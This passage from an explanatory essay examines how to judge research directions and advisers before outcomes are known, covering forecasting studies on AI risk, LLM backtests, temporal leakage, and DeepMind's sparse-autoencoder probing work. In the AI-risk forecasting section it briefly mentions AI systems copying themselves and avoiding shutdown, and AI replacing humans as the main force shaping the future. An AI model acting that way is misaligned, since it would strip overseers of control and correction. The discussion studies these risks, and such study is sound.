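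The exceptions tend to involve changes in quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with weaker filters against clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's. A research direction that yields quick papers by using up the easy results might follow the Facebook pattern, with early gains and later losses.

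The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. One notification feature at Pinterest raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. In an advertising experiment on Pandora, effects after a year could be more than twice as large as after two months.

A "long run" of two months is much shorter than the five years someone may have to wait for an outcome. Agreement of 95% is also less impressive if most experiments lead to the same decision anyway. The workshop's participants were also describing methods their own companies rely on.

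They also agreed that the simplest early sign, the short-run value of the outcome one cares about, is hard to improve on. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a case where this sign did less well. A policy that targeted customers to maximise revenue over one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo on revenue over eighteen months, whereas estimates from a surrogate index soon matched the real eighteen-month effect. The difference may lie in how the short-run results were used. Platforms mostly use them to accept or reject existing proposals, while this policy was designed to maximise them.

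The researcher has no short-run version of "proves valuable" to measure. She is like a travel company whose customers book so rarely that it has to look for other signs of interest. A platform needs many long experiments to learn which signs to trust, and Sigerson and colleagues say that few platforms have enough. A research field that starts a few dozen directions in a decade has far fewer experiments to learn from.

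### Conditional trees

When there are no past cases, people can still ask experts which early events would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, has tried this with the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. In interviews of about an hour, each person first gave a probability of extinction, then named possible earlier events that would change it a lot. These events formed a *conditional tree*, in which each branch shows how much more or less likely the final outcome becomes if an event happens.

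The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it happened or didn't. The team used these estimates to calculate the *value of information*, which is how much the answer to a question would change a person's belief on average. An event that would change someone's mind completely scores low if it will almost certainly never happen.

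The best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove 6.34% of the uncertainty on average. But it covered events up to 2050, which is too late for an early sign. The best question with a 2030 deadline would remove 3.55%. It was about whether AI systems would take away basic freedoms on a large scale, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites would remove 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

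These percentages describe what eight people expected to think, based on judgements that took them at most a minute each. Nobody yet knows whether they would change their minds by that much, or whether they would be right to. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking the size of the change when the questions start to resolve in 2030.

### What two sides expect to learn

If two advisers disagree about a direction, the researcher might look for an early sign that would settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with 22 people, half of them very worried about AI and half sceptical. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading and discussion, in which the sceptics typically spent 80 hours and the worried participants 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by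 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%.

Participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their views the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top questions to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two groups' median members by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

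Arithmetic partly explains why the figure is so low. Suppose one adviser gives a direction a 60% chance of success and another gives it 20%, and both think it has an even chance of passing a milestone. Suppose also that a pass would move their estimates to 80% and 30%, and a failure would move them to 40% and 10%. The gap between them would then be 50 points or 30 points, which averages to the original 40. A sign can therefore inform both advisers without bringing them closer on average. It can bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely the sign is.

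The sceptics and the worried participants disagreed mainly about later events. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 (medians of 90% and 88%). But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Questions that resolve by 2030 can test little of that difference.

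This is an extreme case, because 2030 was only seven years into a 77-year forecast. The disagreement between the researcher's advisers may be easier to settle. She can settle it within a year if they disagree about whether the signal will be strong enough, but not if they disagree about whether anyone will care about the result.

### Accuracy on near and far questions

Early results may be little help in deciding which adviser to believe about later ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, some due within three years and others about risks as far away as 2100. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions have resolved. People who did well on these didn't share any particular view of the long-run risks, and the correlations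 between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts were all close to zero.

The people who were most accurate on short-run questions disagreed about 2100 as much as everyone else did. If they had all agreed, that would have been a reason to take their view seriously. Their disagreement doesn't show that short-run accuracy fails to predict long-run accuracy, because nobody knows the long-run answers.

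The test was also a rough measure of forecasting skill. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that always predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued, so someone could score well by assuming that little would change. Three years of success with that assumption is weak evidence of how well it will hold until 2100.

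Where things did change quickly, which group forecast better depended on the subject. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, and subject experts gave it 24.6%. The largest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The experts did worse on hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. If short-term accuracy on one subject doesn't carry over to another, an adviser's good record on experiments is weak evidence about their strategic judgement.

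The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so the researcher would probably benefit from asking several advisers.

Most of these questions were about what the world would look like, but the researcher wants to know what difference her choice will make. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal, calls the first kind a state forecast and the second an impact forecast. Randomised trials are a good test of impact forecasts because they directly measure the difference a programme makes. In one study, 511 people made 25,980 forecasts about seven trials that had followed participants for at least five years. Experienced forecasters and academics were more accurate than lay people. So people can have some skill at impact forecasts over the researcher's time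 horizon, at least for programmes with a measurable result.

Forecasts of research findings can also be informative. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects from 2020 to 2024, 66 of which have results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. Someone planning a study could therefore trust the forecasts' ranking of effects more than their predicted sizes, as with Adviser C.

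### The case of sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind used early signs to decide whether to continue a research direction. The team had spent much of its effort on *sparse autoencoders*, small neural networks that represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. The team hoped that each feature would match a concept people can understand.

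It may take years to learn whether sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features, make AI systems understandable enough to help with safety. Researchers have no list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, so they relied on substitutes. One was how accurately they could reconstruct the model's original activity from the features. Like many proxies in AI research, reconstruction accuracy can improve even when the features don't. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that it may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later paper, tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three found only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

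Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a better sign. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make possible something that simpler methods could not do. They chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the user disguises the request with a trick that was not in the detector's training examples. A detector that used only a few meaningful features might ignore accidental patterns in those examples and so work better on new tricks.

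The simpler method was a *linear probe*, which adds up the model's internal activity with fixed weights and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, and the linear probes did better. Training the autoencoders on chat conversations, which resemble the task more closely, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The autoencoders did help the team find accidental patterns in its data, though the team thought simpler methods could probably have found them too.

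The team then gave lower priority to fundamental research on autoencoders "for the moment", though it still expected autoencoders to help explore puzzling behaviour in models. It said that this result alone would not have justified the change, but other studies had found similar problems on other tasks. The team also thought good uses should have been easier to find if the method were a major advance.

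The researcher Sam Marks objected that this was the wrong test. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activity into perfectly understandable features with nothing missing, a detector built on a few of them might not beat an ordinary probe. The failure would then be weak evidence about autoencoders in particular. He thought a fairer task was one where suitable training data are hard to get. For example, a program that guesses people's occupations from their biographies may rely on their gender, and a researcher who understands the features could remove that influence without any examples labelled by gender. Marks conceded that just deleting gendered words had worked well there, so the task was easier than he had thought.

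The dispute is over the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more likely worthless autoencoders are to fail the test than valuable ones. Suppose someone gave autoencoders a 30% chance of proving valuable. If valuable autoencoders would fail the test 40% of the time and worthless ones 90% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 16%. If valuable ones would fail 90% of the time and worthless ones 95%, as Marks's argument suggests, a failure lowers it only to 29%.

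A member of the team replied that people really need to detect harmful intent, so it still counts against autoencoders that a simple probe did much better, whatever the reason. He agreed that the tasks could have been chosen much better, but said he had changed his mind because of many disappointments combined.

Many failures can add up, even if each is weak evidence. If each failure is 80% as likely for a valuable method as for a worthless one, four independent failures lower a 30% chance that the method is valuable to about 15%. But these failures were not fully independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which the team cited, also found that simple methods matched autoencoders, but two of its five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, belonged to the DeepMind team. If tests of this sort suit linear probes, as Marks believes, repeating them on other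 data would produce more failures but not much more evidence. The team also acknowledged that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in a method from one that somebody will eventually fix.

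## Can past cases and mentors supply the missing practice?

The researcher needs 142 resolved cases to tell an adviser who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, and her adviser would take about 40 years to provide them. But other people have been starting research directions for decades, and the outcomes of many are known. If the adviser spent an hour judging each old case without knowing how it ended, 142 cases would take about four weeks. An even quicker option for a trainee who wants to improve her own judgement is to ask an experienced colleague what they would do.

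Old cases have real outcomes, but it is hard to keep those outcomes from influencing the judgement. A colleague's answer avoids that problem but may be wrong.

### How a backtest works

In a *backtest*, a judge sees only what people knew at a past date and is scored on what happened afterwards. To test the adviser this way, a funder could pick a date, say 1 January 2016, and a set of directions that people were considering then. It collects the papers, proposals and pilot results available on that date and withholds everything later. The adviser reads the file on each direction and writes down a probability of success, with reasons. Once the adviser has finished, the funder opens the later record, applies a definition of success that it fixed in advance, and calculates the Brier score.

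Testing an adviser on past cases solves two problems with ordinary track records. Advice given in 2026 can't have attracted money to a direction in 2016, so the adviser can't get credit for a success that the advice itself caused. And if the adviser rejects a direction that somebody else went on to pursue, the funder can check whether the rejection was right. The funder still can't check rejections of directions that nobody pursued.

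Old cases may be less relevant, but a backtest can make up for this by using more of them. If relevance halves every five years, a case from 2016 counts for a quarter as much as a new one, so the researcher needs 568 cases from that year instead of 142 new ones. A large funder's archive may well hold that many.

### Knowledge of the outcome

The adviser may already know how the old cases ended. Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore an outcome when he asked them to, and an adviser probably can't either. The funder could remove names or choose obscure cases, but an expert will recognise many of the directions closest to their own work, which are also the most relevant.

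Language models have the same problem if the text they learned from includes the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes forecasting skill from *leakage*, the memorising of outcomes. The usual check for leakage compares a model's performance on events from before and after its training data ended. The paper measures performance relative to a human crowd, by subtracting the model's squared error from the crowd's. If the crowd gave an event 60%, the model gave it 90% and the event happened, the model scores 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15. A much higher average score on the earlier events suggests that the model had memorised some of the outcomes, though those events may also have been easier for it to predict.

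A cleaner comparison would use a version of the model trained only on text that predates all the questions, but that version would be too out of date to represent the current one. This is a serious obstacle because a backtest run in 2026 with a five-year horizon needs a model trained on no text from after 2021.

A web search can also reveal the outcome to the model. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that later facts still appeared in the results and substantially inflated the measured accuracy. One reason is that search engines sometimes give a page the wrong date, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). It is safer to let the model search only a copy of the web saved by that date.

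### Cases with clear endings

The choice of past cases can reveal the answers even to a judge who knows nothing about the outcomes. Suppose a backtest set in 2016 asks whether anyone will detect a certain signal by 2040. In 2026 the funder can score this question only if someone has already detected the signal, so a judge who realises this can answer yes to every such question and always be right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by now.

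Research directions are also hard to backtest because many never clearly end. A successful one leaves papers and perhaps a textbook chapter, while a failed one may leave nothing once the people involved have moved on. Suppose 100 directions started in 2016 and 30 succeeded, but only half of the 70 failures left enough evidence for anyone to recognise them as failures. The backtest then contains 30 successes among 65 cases, or 46%. An adviser who gave every direction a 30% chance of success would look far too pessimistic, despite being perfectly calibrated.

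Books about the history of science are a poor source of cases for a backtest because they mostly cover people who turned out to be right. Chris Olah recommends them in *Research Taste Exercises* for a different purpose, thinking about why some researchers pursued important directions that others ignored. We can avoid favoring successes in a backtest by choosing the cases before looking at how they ended, for example by taking every project that a funder supported in one year.

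### A backtest of research judgement

In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 500 tasks from four fast-moving areas of AI. The tasks were split equally among four types: picking the direction most likely to gain momentum, finding the bottleneck that holds an area back, ranking research options for a team, and deciding where to publish a project. The models could consult only papers from before a cutoff date, without web access. The evidence from after the cutoff covered six months for 306 tasks, three months for 69, and a particular venue's publication cycle for the other 125.

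The test used four models, from the Qwen, GPT, GLM and Gemini families. It ran each model alone, again with a simple search of the older papers, and again inside three *research agents*, programs that have a model search and reason in several steps. The table gives averages over the four models, on scales from 0 to 1.

| | Model alone | With simple search | Research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from earlier evidence | – | 0.54 | 0.59 |
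| Persuasiveness | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Match with later developments | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The agents' answers were better supported and more persuasive, but they matched later developments only slightly better. The persuasiveness scores come from a statistical model that imitates people's ratings of 1,200 answers. The 0.62 is hard to interpret on its own because many tasks have several acceptable answers, so comparing the columns is more informative.

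In one task, an agent had to rank several research options. Its answer scored 0.892 for evidence but only 0.200 for matching what came later. The agent had found that tools for evaluating embodied AI systems, such as robots, were immature, so it ranked work on evaluation last. The reference answer ranked it first because the lack of good evaluation was holding the area back.

Both answers start from the fact that the tools are immature. That is a reason to wait and also a reason to build better tools, and deciding between the two takes strategic judgement. Someone who checked the agent's sources would have found nothing wrong with them. If the researcher checks only her adviser's facts, she will miss this kind of error too.

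Tian and colleagues found similar errors in many answers, such as treating a symptom as a cause. When they had the agents check for these errors before answering, the answers' match with later developments rose by 0.028 on average. This gain was slightly larger than the agents' earlier gain over the models alone, and it came mostly from the answers that had matched least well.

Leakage probably doesn't explain much of the result. The developers say the models' training data ended before 30 September 2025. Tian and colleagues searched 5,000 answers from two of the models for names that had appeared only after the cutoff, and judged that none of the 117 suspicious mentions came from leakage. This check would miss a model that had picked up a general sense of what was about to become popular but didn't name a future paper.

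The six-month horizon is a bigger limitation. It is long enough to see whether a topic attracts more papers, but the researcher wants to know whether her direction will prove valuable in five years.

### Judgement or conformity

A model can do well on such a test by predicting what other researchers will do, whether or not they are right to do it. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) tried to measure the value of ideas more directly by looking at the success of later papers. A language model wrote 200 research ideas on ten AI topics, supposedly from the viewpoint of June 2023. A program then compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea that closely resembled any of these papers received the score of its most successful match, based on citations and acceptance by a leading conference. Otherwise it scored zero.

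A second language model rated the same ideas without seeing any of this. For the 100 ideas that the first model had based on existing papers, the correlation with later impact was −0.29 for rated novelty and 0.25 for rated feasibility. For the other 100, which the first model wrote without consulting any papers, no correlation was clearly different from zero.

The result suggests that novelty ratings from a language model are a poor guide to which ideas will catch on, but we should expect some negative correlation from the scoring method alone. An idea unlike anything before it is less likely to resemble a paper from the next 30 months, and the method counts an untried idea as a failure. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity and notes that the study is small and uses only one judge model.

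Another problem is that the model that wrote the ideas had training data up to December 2023, six months after the supposed cutoff, so it may have been trained on papers it was supposed to anticipate. Jiang describes the six months as a safety margin, but they weaken the test. One of the model's best ideas matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that came out in August 2023.

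*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared whole groups of ideas. Using only papers published up to the end of 2025, six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. The team compared these with the papers that researchers published in the same areas between January and August 2026. As a benchmark, it measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, the models' proposals reached 26% of this benchmark for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas.

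The human papers had an advantage because someone writing in August 2026 could have read what came out in January. But the gap was large, and it remained when two of the models wrote as many proposals as there were papers.

The models matched the problems in human papers far more often than they matched the methods. But when they had to choose problems themselves, they covered a narrow range. In automated research, proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered only 36 different tasks, compared with 200 in the same number of human papers. When the experimenters assigned each proposal a topic, the model covered 125. This is some evidence of weak strategic judgement, since the model could work on most of these tasks but seldom picked them.

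A proposal that matches no later paper might be a poor idea or an opportunity that everyone missed. To find out, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Half of the proposals matched a paper, and half of the papers matched a proposal.

| Average score out of 100 | Proposals with a match | Proposals without | Papers with a match | Papers without |
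|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 39.2 | 37.9 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Expected success | 54.2 | 46.6 | 69.0 | 72.4 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. The expected-success scores support this, but the overall ratings barely do. Human papers without a match did about as well as those with one, so lacking a match isn't in itself a sign of weakness. The comparison between models is also evidence against using matches to measure quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but had the lowest average overall rating, 22.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and had the highest, 46.9. Each average covers only 16 proposals.

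The reviewers can't fully settle the question, because they belong to the research community whose taste is in doubt. Their scores for expected success are also forecasts, which nobody has tested by carrying out the proposals.

Agreement with what the field did next therefore seems to measure mostly conformity, and perhaps some judgement. Conformity can be useful, because a direction that others are about to pursue will have readers and better tools. But anyone who recommended work on graphite oxide in 1958 would have failed every such test for decades. A backtest would come closer to measuring judgement if it covered a longer period, checked which work people still relied on, and compared each judge with a simple rule such as "whatever grew last year will grow again".

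### Predicting which idea works better

The answers to some research questions don't depend on what others choose to pursue. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two methods would score better on a set of standard tests. They trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods from published papers, along with their results. They then tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one method that appeared after the model's training data ended. Using a program that searched older papers, the model picked the better method 77% of the time.

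For comparison, 25 experts in natural language processing judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five experts spending about nine minutes each on every pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained model on 29 (64.4%). The difference of seven pairs could be luck, but the experts did no better than a coin toss on topics they knew well. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after seeing the results, raises accuracy only to 60%.

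Published papers give a skewed sample of ideas, so Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 33 pairs from the unpublished projects of the ideation and execution study. The model was right on 21, or 63.6%. Guessing by coin toss would do at least this well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but doesn't rule out chance. Each pair compared a new idea with an established method, so a judge who always chose the established method might also do well if most of the new ideas failed.

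The training mattered much for GPT-4.1, which scored only about 52% before it. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model whose training data ended in September 2021, rose from 45% to just under 54% with the same training. Wen and colleagues suspect that it lacked both general ability and knowledge of recent research. GPT-3.5-turbo is also one of the few models old enough for a clean backtest over five years, so a poor result in such a test would be weak evidence about current models.

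*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a larger study from a year later, used 11,488 pairs of ideas collected from public rankings of AI methods. After training, a small model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training for the task.

However, the 77.1% doesn't come from a true backtest, because the training and test pairs came from the same years. The two sets shared no ideas, but the model had been trained on the outcomes of similar ideas from the same period. On 705 pairs from 2024 or later and from other areas of AI, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, and the best variant reached 49.1%. These pairs also differed in subject and included more close results, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the later dates.

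A model that scored below 50% may still have done better than guessing, because both teams presented each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, and one that guessed once and stuck to its choice would score 50%. So the untrained models in the earlier study, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than random, may have had some skill.

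Mule and colleagues also trained models to generate reasons for their choices, but the reasons weren't always useful. One of the most accurate variants often generated the reason that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

All these results concern single ideas, which a team can usually test within months. In the researcher's case, the closest equivalent is whether the instrument will work. A direction can prove worthwhile even if a dozen ideas fail, or worthless even if every experiment succeeds. No one seems to have backtested how well people or machines judge whole directions over five years.

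### A mentor's answer as feedback

A trainee who can't wait five years for an outcome can get feedback in minutes by comparing her judgement with a mentor's. Before asking for advice, she writes down what she expects the mentor to recommend and why. If the answer is different, she asks what she overlooked and restates the mentor's argument in her own words until the mentor agrees she has understood it.

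*Research Taste Exercises* describes a version for many ideas at once. The trainee lists her research ideas, a mentor she respects rates each from 1 to 10, and they discuss the ones they disagree about. With twenty ideas a month, she would get 240 ratings a year, compared with perhaps four real outcomes. Olah describes this as a low-effort proxy for testing the ideas, and accepts that each rating is worth less than a result because the trainee gets far more of them.

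He also suggests that a researcher watch what happens when other people try ideas she has had. She may have a hundred ideas for each one she tries, so others will test some of the rest. This gives her real outcomes instead of opinions, though she will mostly hear about the attempts that succeeded.

These are suggestions from experience, and Olah offers no measurements. The best evidence that such practice changes people's judgement comes from firefighters and soldiers.

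### Training with an expert panel

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, wanted to prepare officers for events such as earthquakes, which few of them would ever experience. He gave trainees a written scenario that stopped at several points. At each point, they ranked a few options, such as possible actions or dangers to watch, and wrote down their reasons. They then saw how a panel of experts had ranked the same options, and why. If Hintze couldn't reconcile a disagreement among the experts, he included the minority view. Finally, the trainees noted what they had missed that the experts had seen.

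Hintze tested this method, later called ShadowBox, in 2008 with 29 recently promoted fire officers. All of them worked through four scenarios in one day, but only 14 saw the experts' answers. On the last scenario, those 14 scored 86.9 on average for agreement with the experts, compared with 73.6 for the rest. He didn't account for initial differences between the groups.

Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, report two later trials in which US troops learned, with no instructor, to deal with civilians without creating hostility. In a study of 59 Marines, three hours of practice on paper improved agreement with the experts by 28% relative to a control group. Among 30 soldiers, an hour on a tablet improved it by 21%. Klein and Borders both worked for the company that develops the method, so independent trials would be welcome.

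In all three studies, success meant giving the same answers as the experts. None measured whether the officers fought fires better or the troops made fewer enemies. The studies show that people can learn in a few hours to judge more like a panel of experts, which is an improvement only if the panel is right.

An older experiment comes closer to testing that. In 1950 the psychologists Bloom and Broder had successful students think aloud while answering difficult exam questions, then had weaker students study the transcripts and work out how their own approach differed. Klein and Borders report that the weaker students' scores rose, and those scores didn't depend on a panel's opinion because exam questions have correct answers.

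### Inherited errors

Someone who learns only from a mentor's answers will learn the mentor's mistakes along with everything else. Suppose the mentor's ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with the eventual value of a direction, and after much practice the trainee's ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with the mentor's. If everything she knows about value comes from the mentor, her own ratings have a correlation with value of

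0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

This is a large gain for a novice who started at zero. But if the mentor's ratings are unrelated to value, hers will be too, even though she will see herself agreeing with the mentor more and more. If her correlation was 0.3 at the start and the mentor's is only 0.2, the same practice will lower hers to 0.18.

Wen and colleagues' study shows that this can happen with a whole panel of experts. A course built on the panel's majority answers for those 45 pairs would have taught trainees to match judgements that were right 22 times. The trainees would have scored higher on agreement without getting better at predicting which idea works.

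A mentor's mistakes can also last longer once someone else shares them. For example, the adviser who gave up on shared datasets after one failure may teach a trainee to stop suggesting them, and then neither will see a result that could correct the mistake. According to a theory that Klein helped develop, experts tend to keep a flawed understanding until something like a serious failure forces them to revise it. When failures take five years to appear, an adviser can pass on a mistaken view to several generations of students in the meantime.

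*Research Taste Exercises* quotes the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy, who thinks that most of his errors in research came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. He recalls that most of his best work began with ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since we seldom hear from people who ignored their mentors and failed. He suspects that many doctoral students would struggle if they had to set their own direction from the start.

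A trainee can reduce the risk by combining mentors with old cases. She could ask several possible mentors to judge the same fifty past directions, chosen without regard to how they ended, and learn from those who did best. Fifty cases are too few to separate good mentors from slightly better ones, but they may be enough to identify one whose ratings are worthless. She could also compare the mentors' reasons with the real outcomes, as Bloom and Broder's students could compare a successful student's reasoning with the correct answer. If nobody has prepared such cases, she could make a small start with one of Olah's exercises, in which researchers list the ways their own community's taste has been wrong over the last few years and make the best case they can for a neighbouring group with different taste.

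## How can one judge an adviser whose record is not yet in?

Few advisers have been backtested, and the researcher's own adviser has made too few judgements with known outcomes for a test to be worthwhile. The researcher still has to decide how much to believe the answer she gets.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed a version of this problem in which a novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and can't check either claim. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a novice's trust in an expert as blind because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that she may have her own reasons for thinking one expert's case is better. He listed five possible sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals (including formal qualifications), the experts'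 interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman thought the track record might be the best of the five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge an expert. In 2000, only someone with training could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who learns that someone repeatedly gets such predictions right can infer that this person has expertise, without becoming an expert herself.

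That only works once the date has passed, and the researcher can't wait that long. But Goldman adds that once a novice has verified a few experts, she can extend some trust to the people they trained or vouch for. If the adviser spent ten years working under someone whose record is mostly in and is good, that is some reason to trust the adviser. It is a weaker reason than the adviser's own good record would be, since some experts are poor at passing on what they know.

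Before the record is in, one can still judge the adviser's arguments. A complete novice usually can't assess them directly, but Goldman thinks she can learn something from watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick and fluent answers are a weaker sign, because practised debaters give them too. The researcher is better placed than Goldman's novice, since she can check much of what the adviser claims about the instrument. But as the *ForeSci* backtest showed, better-supported answers may be hardly any more accurate about what happens next. A well-argued answer is therefore good evidence that the adviser knows the field, but much weaker evidence that they can predict its direction.

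Third parties' appraisals of an adviser are only as good as what those parties have seen. Universities give degrees to people who have mastered the methods and facts that their examiners consider fundamental, so Goldman treats a qualification as one more form of agreement. *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?* (Allchin, 1999) describes credibility among scientists as a stand-in for reliability, much as a microscope image stands in for the specimen. Credibility works as a stand-in if somebody has compared it with actual reliability. An experimentalist's colleagues have seen how far more of her experiments turned out than of her research directions, so her reputation for choosing good directions may be based on the quality of her experiments.

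Evidence about an adviser's interests is fully available before the outcome is known, because one can already find out who is paying. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that company money distorted anything, since companies may sponsor research mainly on drugs they already expect to do well. Either way, a reader who knew that a drug company had sponsored a study could have predicted, without reading it, that its conclusion was unlikely to be unfavourable.

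The same caution applies to an adviser who works on the direction in question and would welcome a capable recruit. A bias that the whole field shares is harder to allow for. Goldman points out that a research community competing for money may habitually exaggerate its evidence to outsiders, in which case a second specialist will repeat the exaggeration.

One can also easily check in advance whether other experts agree. How much their agreement should count depends on how good each of them is at this kind of question and where they got their opinions.

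### From checkable questions to research directions

The adviser does have a record from years of predicting whether instruments would work and whether results would hold up. Most of those predictions resolved within months. *Indirect calibration* means using an adviser's accuracy on questions like these, which people can check, to infer their reliability on questions nobody can check.

The term comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who described in *The Advancement of Science* (1993) how scientists decide how much authority to grant each other. As Goldman summarises it, a scientist calibrates a colleague directly by comparing the colleague's opinions with her own, and indirectly by relying on other scientists she has already assessed. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, applies the idea to whole fields. An outsider can't tell good particle physics from bad, but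 nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works.

The link is strong for reactors because they would fail if the physics behind them were badly wrong. It is much weaker for advisers, since an adviser can be right about every instrument and still be wrong about every direction. This weakness can be quantified.

Suppose that on checkable questions the adviser says yes to 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If this skill carries over to research directions, then out of 100 directions like the researcher's, the adviser will say yes to 24 of the 30 good ones and 14 of the 70 poor ones. A yes raises her estimate from 30% to

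24 / (24 + 14) ≈ 63%

Now suppose there is only an even chance that the skill carries over, and that otherwise the adviser's answer is no better than a coin toss. The probability of a yes is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% for a good direction and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 35% for a poor one. A yes now raises her estimate to

0.3 × 0.65 / (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35) ≈ 44%

| Chance that the skill carries over | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no |
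|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 75% | 53% | 14% |
| 50% | 44% | 19% |
| 25% | 37% | 24% |
| 0% | 30% | 30% |

The 44% is a little less than halfway between 30% and 63% because a yes makes it slightly more likely that the advice she received came from a coin toss. A skilled adviser would say yes to only 38% of such directions, while a coin toss would give a yes to half of them.

Another thousand checkable questions would measure the 80% and the 20% more precisely but wouldn't change the even chance. To change that, she has to ask what made the adviser right. *Evaluating expertise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts counting an expert's correct predictions with examining the habits that make the expert accurate. The second approach works even when there is no record, and it gives a better idea of how far the expertise extends. If an adviser predicts instruments well because they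 read technical specifications closely, that skill won't help them guess which results other scientists will care about. But if they predict well because they always look up how often similar projects have worked, that habit could help with directions too.

This still requires guessing which habits matter, and an impressive method can be useless. The researcher can reduce the guesswork by testing the adviser on checkable questions that resemble hers, such as which of last year's results other groups will build on within two years. Even then, she shouldn't assume that the skill extends to predictions five years out, since the most accurate short-range forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament disagreed as much as anyone about the long run.

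### Independent and repeated opinions

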